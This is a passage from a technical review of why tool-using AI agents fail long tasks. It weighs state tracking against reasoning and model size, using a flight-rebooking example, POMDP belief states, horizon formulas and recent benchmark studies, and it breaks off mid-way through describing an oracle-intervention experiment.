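# State tracking, reasoning and model size in long tasks for tool-using AI agents

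## What an agent must keep track of, and the two claims about it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so developers put it inside a program that runs the searches, commands or payments it requests, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Agents write software, operate desktop programs and handle customer-service cases, and a single task can take hundreds of tool calls. They often fail at tasks that long, and researchers disagree about why.

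Two linked claims recur in the recent literature. The first is that keeping track of where the task stands, rather than reasoning ability, limits agents on long tasks. The second is that a smaller model with a structured plan can do as well as a larger one. Whether either is true depends a good deal on what "state", "reasoning" and "planning" mean. Researchers use those words differently, so it helps to define them with one small example task.

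Suppose a company has booked three employees, Ana, Ben and Carla, on Thursday flights to Lisbon, and then their meeting moves a day earlier. An agent is told to get all three to Lisbon by Wednesday night, spend at most $900 in total on new tickets, and cancel the old ones. This takes about twelve tool calls: three each to look up the existing bookings, search for flights, buy seats and cancel the old tickets.

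### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same cycle would work for the Lisbon job. The software puts the user's instruction and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

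Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness, the software around the model, as the scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent: the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model receives. Managing what the model receives matters because the interface through which programs reach Anthropic's Claude models keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to send the past actions again at every turn. At each step, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text the harness sends at that step.

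In the simplest design, that text is the history, the full record of earlier thoughts, tool calls and results. The history grows with each step. In the Lisbon job, with one call per request, the harness will have sent the first booking record to the model twelve times by the time the model writes its closing message. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Bolin explains that when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Until then, each new prompt repeats the previous one word for word and adds the latest material at the end.

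### History and task state

The agent needs much less at any moment. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task state as the requirements to satisfy, the actions already completed, the artifacts produced and the facts discovered. Suppose the agent has made eight calls to look up three bookings, run three searches, and buy a seat for Ana at $300 and one for Ben at $180. The task state fits in a few lines.

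| Item | Where it stands after call eight |
|---|---|
| Money | $480 spent, $420 left |
| Ana | new seat bought, old ticket still live |
| Ben | new seat bought, old ticket still live |
| Carla | no new seat, old ticket still live |
| To do | buy Carla's seat for at most $420, then cancel three old tickets |

The history at the same point holds three booking records, three long lists of flights and two receipts. The running total of $480 need not appear anywhere in it. To get that figure, the model has to find both receipts and add them up, and it has to do so again at the next step unless the total is written down. Some of the fares in Carla's list may have sold out since the search, but the list won't show this. The main criticism of ordinary harnesses in *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) is that old observations stay in the prompt long after they stop being true, so the model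 must keep separating current facts from outdated ones. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping a separate record of progress, since the model then doesn't have to reconstruct that progress from the whole history for later decisions.

This is a different problem from remembering a conversation. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, point out that answering a question about an old chat changes nothing. But buying Ben's ticket changes what Carla's may cost. If the agent bought Ben a seat on the wrong day, any later step that relied on that purchase may also be wrong, and the agent must work out how far back to go. Chen and colleagues conclude that a store of notes searched by topic is the wrong tool, since a search for "Carla" will not bring up Ben's receipt.

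### Why a summary can stand in for the history

The idea that an actor can discard its past if it keeps the right summary is much older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels slip and many corridors look the same, so it never knows for certain where it is. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes such situations mathematically. The actor cannot see the state of the world directly. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities and produces an observation that gives partial information about the state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions.

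The robot cannot know its state, but it can keep a probability for each place it might be. Kaelbling and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new probability of being in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, $T$ is the chance that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the chance of seeing $o$ on arrival. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The right-hand side contains only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation.

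Their smallest example is a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with an equal chance of being in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. These probabilities are the robot's belief state. If they are computed properly, no further detail about the past, such as having tried to move east twice, would improve the robot's knowledge of where it is or its expected reward. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

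The Lisbon job has the same structure. The hidden state is what the airline's database holds, the actions are tool calls and the observations are the replies. A receipt removes most of the uncertainty, so the belief state is close to the short table above, plus some doubt about which seats are still on sale. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) apply the argument directly to language-model agents. When they give an agent an accurate statement of the current state, they treat the earlier history as unnecessary and can delete it.

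All this holds in principle, but it depends on the summary being properly computed. Kaelbling's robot can do this because it has a map and knows how often its wheels slip. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ideal summary exists in theory for agent tasks, but neither the rules of the environment nor the way to compute the summary is known. Standard agents therefore use the full history instead. A real summary can also leave out something the agent later needs. *SAM* (2026) observes that the information relevant to the next decision is often a small part of the history, but something from any earlier stage may become relevant again. If Ben's booking record says that he needs wheelchair assistance, a summary that tracks only money and seats will omit this need.

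Keeping everything by default is also risky. *PABU*'s fallback would be harmless if models used the history as the formula does, taking the same action whenever two histories have the same implications. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language models generally do not do this. A model may act differently if the two receipts are reordered or reworded, even though the facts are the same.

### Four ways to get the Lisbon job wrong

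Reasoning, in the first claim, means drawing the right conclusion from facts in view. Suppose the search for Carla returns a flight that lands in Madrid at 14:10 and another that leaves Madrid at 13:40, and the agent picks the two as her route. The mistake is in the inference, and a record of earlier steps would not have prevented it, because both times are in the latest result.

Planning is deciding which steps to take, and in what order, by considering their later consequences. The agent makes a planning error if it cancels Ben's old ticket first and then finds that the last seat on the new flight has gone. Each step was legitimate, and the user had asked for the cancellation. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in general terms, treating ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy rule that picks whichever action scores best at the moment,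 whereas planning scores an action by its later consequences.

Execution is carrying out a settled plan. The agent makes an execution error if, for example, it correctly decides to buy Ana a seat on Wednesday's 18:20 flight but enters Thursday's date in the purchase call.

State management is recording, updating, checking and recalling the task state. After call eight, the agent proceeds as though it had spent $300, because it never added Ben's $180 to the total. It finds Carla a seat for $550, adds that to $300, gets $850 and buys the seat. The real total is $1,030. The agent's addition, comparison with the budget and order of steps were all correct. With the correct starting figure, it would have had to look for a seat under $420.

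Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also uses flight booking to separate planning from execution, but it defines each execution step as retrieving information and combining it with what the agent already has. That includes updating the total, so the $300 mistake would be an execution error under this definition. Wang and colleagues would attribute Ben's early cancellation to reasoning, because they use "reasoning" to mean greedy choice. Two researchers can therefore examine the same failed run and reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning was the problem.

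Some errors are hard to classify even with fixed definitions. Suppose the agent tries to buy Carla's new ticket, and the airline replies that it is holding her seat for twenty minutes until payment clears. The agent records her as done and cancels her old ticket, and the hold lapses. This could be a state error, because the record says "bought" when it should say "held". It could also be a reasoning error, because the agent had the notice and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It even looks like Ben's case, where the agent cancelled before the new seat was secure. Someone who only reads the log afterwards has to guess which error it was. One way to find out would be to rerun the step with the correct entry, "held, not paid". If the agent still cancels, the record was not the problem.

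### The two claims and what they rest on

The bottleneck claim is that state management, not reasoning, limits agents on long tasks. The size claim is that structured planning lets smaller models match larger ones. A structured plan here means a plan in a fixed form that the harness can read or enforce, such as a checklist or a graph of which step depends on which. Between them the claims need four premises:

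1. Agents get most single steps right and still fail long tasks.
2. Those failures come from a wrong or missing task state.
3. Repairing the state helps more than better reasoning does.
4. Structure supplies what a larger model would otherwise supply.

The first three belong to the bottleneck claim. The first alone proves little, because even rare reasoning errors would make a job with enough steps fail. It's also possible that the second and third are not both true. In a plain harness, the model works out the state by reading its history, which is a kind of reasoning. Rakhsha and colleagues describe it this way, with an agent that must gather information from past interactions and reason about how each action changed things. A stronger reasoner might add up the receipts correctly every time, in which case better reasoning would fix a failure of state tracking.

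*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a preprint whose first version is dated 10 June 2026, is probably the clearest statement of the bottleneck position. It attributes many long-task failures to unstable state, uncontrolled additions to memory, tool side effects and a lack of ways to recover, and argues that single-turn reasoning errors or weak models do not adequately explain them. Its solution, borrowed from databases, allows the model only to propose changes to the state. A separate software layer keeps the authoritative copy, checks each proposal, commits it or rolls it back, and logs what happened. In the Lisbon job, that layer would store the $480, so the model could not overwrite it by forgetting a receipt.

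The July version of *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* accepts that stronger models may make fewer invalid proposals, but argues that they still need durable state, permission limits and audit trails. That seems right, just as a bank needs a ledger however good its clerks are. But this need does not establish that poor state tracking causes most of the failures, which is what the second premise requires. The August version adds a stage in which software simulates the consequences of several candidate actions before committing to one, so even this account now gives planning a large part. It also describes itself as conceptual, with a working system and a benchmark still to come, so it does not test its position.

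Others have reached similar views from building systems. Ma and colleagues at Alibaba say the difficulty lies in sustaining coherent progress across many dependent actions, not in any individual step, and they treat long tasks as a problem of managing task state. Badhe and colleagues say that long procedures make execution a systems problem "rather than purely a reasoning problem", which allows that reasoning may be part of it. A survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, identifies keeping state consistent as a core bottleneck once agents make long chains of calls that change things. *InfiAgent* (2026) proposes keeping the task state separate from the text the model reasons over, but acknowledges that this does not improve the model's reasoning itself. A broader view is that the harness as a whole is now the binding constraint. Sinha and colleagues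 support only the negative half of the bottleneck claim, since they blame execution and say that others have mistaken execution failures for reasoning failures.

Different researchers support the size claim, and some of them reject the diagnosis behind the first claim. Wang and colleagues argue that a small model with lookahead can beat a larger one without it, but they study settings where the state is fully known, so they see planning as what models lack. Xu and colleagues find that smaller models can compete with a single large one when planning, tool calling and summarizing are split into separate roles. *GAVEL* (2026), which checks a model's plans against an explicit graph of the world, also favours structure, but as a complement to a stronger model. In its account, the stronger model makes fewer mistakes about what the task means, and the graph catches actions that are impossible in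 the current situation. The fourth premise is a stronger claim, that structure can substitute for size.

The Lisbon job shows where such a substitution is most plausible. A harness with a dependency list can block the cancellation of Ben's old ticket until it has a receipt for his new one, and a few lines of code can add up the receipts. Neither safeguard depends on the model's size. But the harness would still allow the impossible connection in Madrid unless someone had written a check for that too.

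## Why agents fail long tasks made of easy steps

Simple arithmetic largely explains the first premise, that agents get most single steps right and still fail long tasks. If an agent makes each of the twelve calls in the Lisbon job correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it succeeds with probability $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%. On a job of a hundred calls, the same agent would succeed less than 1% of the time. It is harder to tell whether those mistakes come from faulty reasoning, or whether a model can reason soundly and still lose track of where it is in the task.

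### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha and colleagues work out how long a task can get before a model's chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $H$ steps right in a row with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to the chosen level $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

$$p^H = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

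With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, the result is 13.5, so by step 14 the run is more likely than not to contain an error. The values in the table are also rounded up to the next whole step.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 6 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 52 steps |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single questions, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tests can flatten out while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing fast. Their horizons count steps, whereas the better-known time horizons from the evaluation group METR measure how long a task takes a skilled person. The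 right-hand column matters more to a company that wants its bookings correct 19 times out of 20. At 99% step accuracy, the agent's chance of having made no errors falls below that standard at the sixth of the twelve Lisbon calls.

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. Real agents violate both assumptions. The formula overestimates the horizon if accuracy falls as the run goes on, and underestimates it if the agent notices and fixes mistakes, such as by getting a refund for a ticket it bought for the wrong day.

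The formula counts reasoning errors and state-tracking errors the same way, so it can't show which kind caused a failure. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the reasoning from the task and check whether the model still fails.

### A running total, with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues did this in reply to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles of increasing length and took their eventual collapse as a sign that they could not really reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong. They argue that the models evidently had the plan but failed to carry it out.

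In their own task, the prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word. It has to look up the number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing out any reasoning. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57. Because the task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only has to work out the next total.

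They tested two families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the horizon formula, that corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95%, clearly below its first-turn accuracy. Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of single turns directly, counting an update as correct if it was right relative to the previous reply, even when that reply was wrong. This accuracy fell as the run went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy fails even on this simple task.

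Sinha and colleagues split the task up to find where models fail. Models that only had to look up numbers were nearly perfect over long runs, and so were models that only had to add two numbers. Accuracy started to slip when models were given each number and had to add it to their own running total. It slipped much faster in the full task, where they also had to look up each number. The researchers attribute most of the decline to managing state. That seems fair, but the gap between the last two versions suggests that keeping a running total is much harder when the model also has to look something up.

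The model's last reply contains the running total, so the task state is already in the prompt. Unlike the Lisbon agent, the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from old receipts. It still fails, so having the right figure somewhere in the history is not enough to prevent failure.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could decline over a run because the prompt gets longer with every turn, and models tend to do worse with long prompts. It could also decline because the model's own wrong answers stay in the prompt and make new wrong answers more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

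Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err after seeing its own errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all much larger than the models in the main experiment, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. They still got worse as the planted errors increased, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a page of wrong sums is to write another wrong sum.

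Sinha and colleagues also looked for this effect in more realistic tasks. They reviewed failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because they come from searching the annotations for repeated mistakes, and some of the matching labels, such as "inefficient plan", could equally describe bad planning.

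They tried remedies that a harness could apply. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns let it continue correctly for longer, because the latest total summarizes everything relevant in the past, just as the belief state does for Kaelbling's robot. The same method would be dangerous in the Lisbon job, where it could drop Ben's receipt. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, then filled their context windows with checking and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

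### What size and thinking change

Planted errors did not have the same effect on thinking models, which developers train to write out extended reasoning before they answer. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step did not achieve this. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the thinking models' result. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a text the way it began, and the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

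Thinking also let models do more work in a single turn. In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words in one message, asked for the total, and looked for the longest list it summed correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, failed beyond six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better for comparing performance with and without thinking than for ranking current models.

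Adding numbers is a fairly easy test, because a model can in theory add them in parallel and in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of small matrices to multiply, a task that computer scientists believe is inherently more sequential. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices. As with sums, thinking before answering helped a lot. When Gemma 3 12B was tested on the running total, taking a majority vote over many separate short attempts helped only slightly, much less than using the same amount of text to reason step by step.

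This evidence partly supports the bottleneck claim and partly weakens it. The models failed at a task that required no planning or recall of knowledge, only operations they could perform almost perfectly in isolation. That is hard to describe as a lack of reasoning ability in the usual sense. But the most effective remedy in the study was to let the model reason at greater length. If reasoning improves execution this much, an agent's poor execution is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't matter.

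A correct plan did not make up for model size on the task that Sinha and colleagues tested. They gave every model a perfect plan, one step at a time, which is more than most structured plans offer, and the larger models still kept going for longer. This was also true in a version with ten words per turn and with thinking or step-by-step prompting switched on. Size would matter much less if a harness kept the running total in code, because the model would no longer be doing that work. Sinha and colleagues doubt that this always works, since many real steps are too fuzzy to program and calling the right tool at the right time is itself part of execution.

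The researchers caution that keeping accurate running totals is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, because real agents choose among many possible actions, several plans may be correct, and some mistakes are easy to undo.

### A threshold at 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about long written reasoning. They study tasks in which the model must keep track of a single exact state without error at every step. In the main task, the model sees a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must rearrange it into a target order by swapping neighbours, writing down the new row after each swap. For example, turning 1 2 3 into 3 2 1 takes three swaps, through 2 1 3 and 2 3 1. Four other artificial tasks involve simulating a simple machine, doing chains of arithmetic, evaluating logic circuits and tracing variables through Python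 code. Three more use selected problems from existing benchmarks for software repair, web navigation and database queries.

Across twelve models, accuracy on the swapping task fell below 50% at between 19 steps, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 31 steps, for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the benchmark problems, accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 fell below 50% at 19 to 26 steps. A lack of space in the context window doesn't seem to cause the drop. When Guo and colleagues cut the window of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 8,000, its accuracy still fell below 50% at about 28 steps.

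They describe the decline with an error rate that grows with depth. For GPT-4o, the fitted chance of an error at step $d$, given that all earlier steps were right, is

$$\epsilon(d) = 0.02 + 0.001\,d$$

This comes to about 2% at the start and 4% at step 20. If the rate stayed at 2%, the horizon formula would put the 50% point at 35 steps. Because the rate rises, the 50% point comes at 22 steps. Like Sinha and colleagues, Guo and colleagues find that assuming constant accuracy overestimates the horizon, although their equation only describes the data they fitted it to and doesn't explain why the rate rises.

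Telling a model how many steps the best solution needed raised accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on problems deeper than 20 steps. Encouraging it to think longer added about one point, as did further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 ideal solutions. Giving models a program that solves the puzzle helped far more, raising accuracy on the deeper problems from 17–42% to 76–94%.

The last result is the main one. The program is an exact solver that finds the whole sequence of swaps. It does both the planning and the bookkeeping, so the gain doesn't show how much of the difficulty was bookkeeping. Guo and colleagues say that the gain with a perfect solver is an upper limit on what delegation can achieve. The remaining failures occurred when models garbled the request to the solver or miscopied its answer, which small models did more often. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 76% with the solver, while Qwen 2.5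 72B scored 28% without it and 88% with it.

Guo and colleagues have also retreated from much of their theory. In the abstract of the first version, they attributed the failures to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. They said the extra training confirmed an "architectural ceiling", and the paper included a theorem that no training could lift accuracy much beyond the threshold. In the revision, they soften the abstract and replace the theorem about training with a pattern observed in one small model. They keep a bound on capacity but no longer treat total capacity as the limiting factor, because in their own example, which uses rough guesses for GPT-4o's dimensions, the bound allows about 18,000 bits per step, while a row of sixteen items needs only 44. They also found that thresholds rise with the width of a model's internal layers, but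 they concede that parameter count fits the thresholds of the same four models at least as well.

So the measured thresholds still hold, but the argument that they are built into the design of language models is much weaker than it first appeared. Larger models get further here too, though the number of steps grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Llama reached 20 steps with 8 billion parameters and 28 with 70 billion.

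### How 31 steps and 2,176 steps can both be right

A "step" is a different amount of work in each study, so the two sets of results are less incompatible than they look. Sinha and colleagues required 80% accuracy in the long-list test and Guo and colleagues only 50%, so using the same standard would widen the apparent gap.

The instructions for the long-list test specify what to do with every word, whereas in the swapping task the model has to find the sequence of swaps itself while tracking the order of the row. One bad choice can therefore make it fail even if it records every row correctly. It also has more to track, because a row of sixteen items can be in any of about 21 trillion orders, while a running total usually has four digits or fewer. The sum also allows shortcuts that the swaps don't, because the model can group the numbers in any way.

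These differences are probably not the whole explanation. The simple machine that Guo and colleagues had models simulate has at most sixteen states, and the model only has to follow a string of inputs, yet the thresholds fell in the same range. The test settings may matter as much as the task. Guo and colleagues limited visible answers to 8,192 tokens and ran the reasoning models at medium effort, and they acknowledge that some of the decline on the deepest problems may come from answers that hit the token limit. Most of the models they tested are also older than GPT-5. But age can't explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.5 had a threshold of only 27 despite being newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, which summed 432 numbers.

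The hundreds of steps in Sinha and colleagues' results come from thinking models working through one long message, but their non-thinking models failed within 15 turns, sooner than any of the thresholds in *The Deterministic Horizon*. The number of steps a language model can take before it loses track depends on the size of the state, on whether the model must also choose the steps, and on how much it may write down along the way, so neither paper supports a single number for all cases.

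### Counting squares in a corridor

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed the choices from a planning puzzle and still found a limit at about the same point. Sokoban is a computer game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their version has one box in a straight corridor, with the player at one end and the goal at the other, so the correct answer is the same move repeated the right number of times. The model receives the map as rows of typed characters, with a hash sign for each piece of wall.

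Monti and colleagues tested the thinking models DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long in four orientations. Accuracy was good on short corridors, fell steeply on medium ones and collapsed on long ones, with problems starting at around 25 to 30 moves. They attribute most of the decline to counting errors. If a model has a small chance of losing count at each square, its chance of getting the whole corridor right shrinks with length as the horizon formula describes. The fit isn't perfect, since GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at a length of about 50, possibly because it had memorized something similar. On long corridors, models also got stuck repeating the same move or thought until they reached the output limit.

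In the second half of the study, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the puzzle in a formal language, and a planning program computed the moves. This ruled out illegal moves but improved results only modestly. The model wrote an invalid description in seven of 320 runs. Much more often, it wrote a valid description of the wrong corridor, and the program solved that corridor correctly with moves that stopped short of the real goal.

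In the swapping task, Guo and colleagues gave the model the starting row and the target in a form that it could copy straight into the solver, and accuracy rose sharply. In the Sokoban corridors, by contrast, the model had to produce the starting state itself, and its mistakes went into the solver. An agent's planner or state store can likewise be dependable and still give wrong results if the model enters the wrong information. For example, even if a harness adds up the Lisbon receipts correctly, the agent will still overspend if the model copied $180 as $130.

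It is less certain how much these failures reveal about tracking state over time, because misjudging a corridor's length at the outset is closer to misreading a document than to forgetting what happened ten steps ago. The models did worse on vertical corridors, which suggests that the layout of the text was part of the problem, and Monti and colleagues think that numbering the rows and columns might help. They treat the corridors as a basic check, and results there may not carry over to richer puzzles. Still, the models failed at a puzzle that requires almost no planning, even with a flawless planner.

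### Is tracking state a kind of reasoning?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still reject the claim that state tracking, rather than reasoning, limits agents, because working out the new state is itself an inference. On this view, "the agent lost track of the budget" and "the agent reasoned badly about the budget" describe the same event, so the claim has no content.

The best evidence on this comes from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether planning is one ability or several. They tested open-weight models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions of eight kinds from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark built on formal planning problems. Each model answered directly or with thinking on, and most also worked inside an agent harness with files for notes.

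To analyze the answers, they borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model a level of ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and the chance of a correct answer rises with the gap between them. The version with the best balance between fit and simplicity used two abilities whose chances multiply:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

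Here $\sigma$ converts each gap into a probability. A model with a 90% chance on the first factor and a 20% chance on the second gets the question right 18% of the time. Strength in one ability therefore can't make up for weakness in the other. A version that let one ability compensate for the other was hardly better at predicting held-out answers than a version with a single ability.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning and the second structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers whether an action is possible now, which facts change after an action, and whether a given plan reaches its goal. Structural enumeration covers which facts could ever become true, and which must become true on every route to the goal. In the Lisbon job, an agent needs operational reasoning to work out that $420 is left after Ben's purchase, and structural enumeration to work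 out whether any remaining combination of seats gets everyone there within the budget.

Operational ability, which covers questions about single actions, rose strongly with model size and with thinking. Structural ability, which is closer to planning, stayed almost flat with size, and thinking and note files, if anything, lowered it slightly. Updating the state after an action is part of operational ability, and it improves with the same things that people expect to improve reasoning. This supports the sceptic, because state tracking should have stayed flat if it were a separate faculty that better reasoning could not improve.

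Huang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they gave Qwen3.5 27B a complete and correct list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about what can be reached rose from 57% to 70%, while its accuracy on state updates barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The list did not help with every structural question. Accuracy did not improve on questions about unavoidable facts, and it stayed near 10% on questions about which actions could ever become possible. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it usually described the problem wrongly and did worse than before, much as GPT-5-mini did with the corridors.

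The same study also contains evidence for the other side. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. On questions about state updates, the probe was right 88% of the time. In 45% of all cases on those questions, the probe was right and the model's stated judgement was wrong. In those cases, the model apparently had the information needed for the correct update but did not use it in its answer, so the failure is poorly described as an inability to work out the update.

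These questions each cover a single moment in a planning problem, so they don't test whether a model can make many updates in a row and carry the results forward, as an agent must. The running-total experiment shows that models can fail to carry results forward even when each update is trivial. Dropping old turns from the prompt also improved the totals, although it didn't make any model better at addition.

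I would therefore separate state management into reasoning, which is working out what an action changed, and bookkeeping, which is keeping the result intact and finding it again. Models get better at the reasoning as they get larger and think longer, while a few lines of code can do the bookkeeping. Thinking helps with both, which makes its success hard to interpret. A model that writes out its reasoning draws more inferences, but it also has partial results to read back. The failure of majority voting fits the explanation that partial results help, since many short attempts don't give the model any to build on.

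A narrower version of the bottleneck claim holds. Some failures on long tasks come from bookkeeping, and a harness can prevent those without a better model. Others look like lost state but begin with a wrong inference about what just happened. In the Lisbon job, for example, a ledger would not stop an agent from recording Carla's held seat as bought. Finding the share of each kind takes experiments that give the agent the true state and count the failures that remain.

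## Testing the bottleneck with perfect state and perfect plans

To measure how many tasks an agent fails because it loses track of state, an experimenter can give it the true state and count how many more it completes. Giving the agent the best next step instead measures the effect of poor planning. In these experiments, known as oracle interventions, the bottleneck is the part of the agent that raises success the most when it alone is corrected.

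This definition can mislead when two parts fail together. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs like the Lisbon one under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| | Agent's own plan | Perfect plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own record of the state | 30% | 40% |
| Perfect state | 35% | 85% |

Planning is the bottleneck by the definition, because a perfect plan adds ten points and perfect state adds only five, but the two together add 55. If help never turns a success into a failure, 30 of the jobs succeed unaided, 5 need only the true state, 10 need only the plan, 40 need both, and 15 fail regardless. An agent that has forgotten Ben's $180 and cancels old tickets too early will still fail the job if someone repairs only one of those faults. A team that repaired only the state would see a gain of five points and wrongly conclude that state hardly mattered.

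Averaging the effects doesn't fix this. Perfect state adds 5 points without the perfect plan and 45 with it, an average of 25, and the plan adds an average of 30. Most of the avoidable failures involve both problems at once, but these averages make the problems look separate and nearly equal in size. Researchers therefore have to test the combined condition and report its result separately.

### Three small worlds with known answers

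Rakhsha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with language-model agents. They built three game-like worlds in which a program can compute the best moves at any time. Real tasks are harder to use because they often allow many equally good routes, and someone would have to work out the best next step from every point on each of them.

In ListWorld, the agent has to shorten a list by removing one element per turn, working from left to right. Suppose it must turn [4, 7, 1, 9, 3] into [4, 1, 3]. Python counts positions from zero, so the 7 is at position 1 and the 9 is at position 3. Once the agent removes the 7, the 9 moves to position 2. An agent that still tries to remove the 9 from position 3 deletes the final 3 instead and can't put it back. The environment doesn't display the shortened list, so the agent has to work it out from the original list and its past removals.

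In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a node with a certain value. It can ask for the children of only one node at a time, so it has to keep track of which branches it hasn't explored. In GridWorld, it crosses a square board to reach a goal within a limited number of moves. The prompt lists the goal and all the holes at the start, and stepping into a hole uses up three extra moves.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three kinds of help. The state oracle adds a short, accurate summary of the current state. The plan oracle describes one small subtask on an optimal route that the agent can do in a single turn without looking ahead. History pruning deletes the record of earlier turns. Pruning alone would leave the agent unable to tell what the current state was, so they used it only with the state oracle. That left six conditions: no help, state, plan, state and plan, state with pruning, and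 all three.

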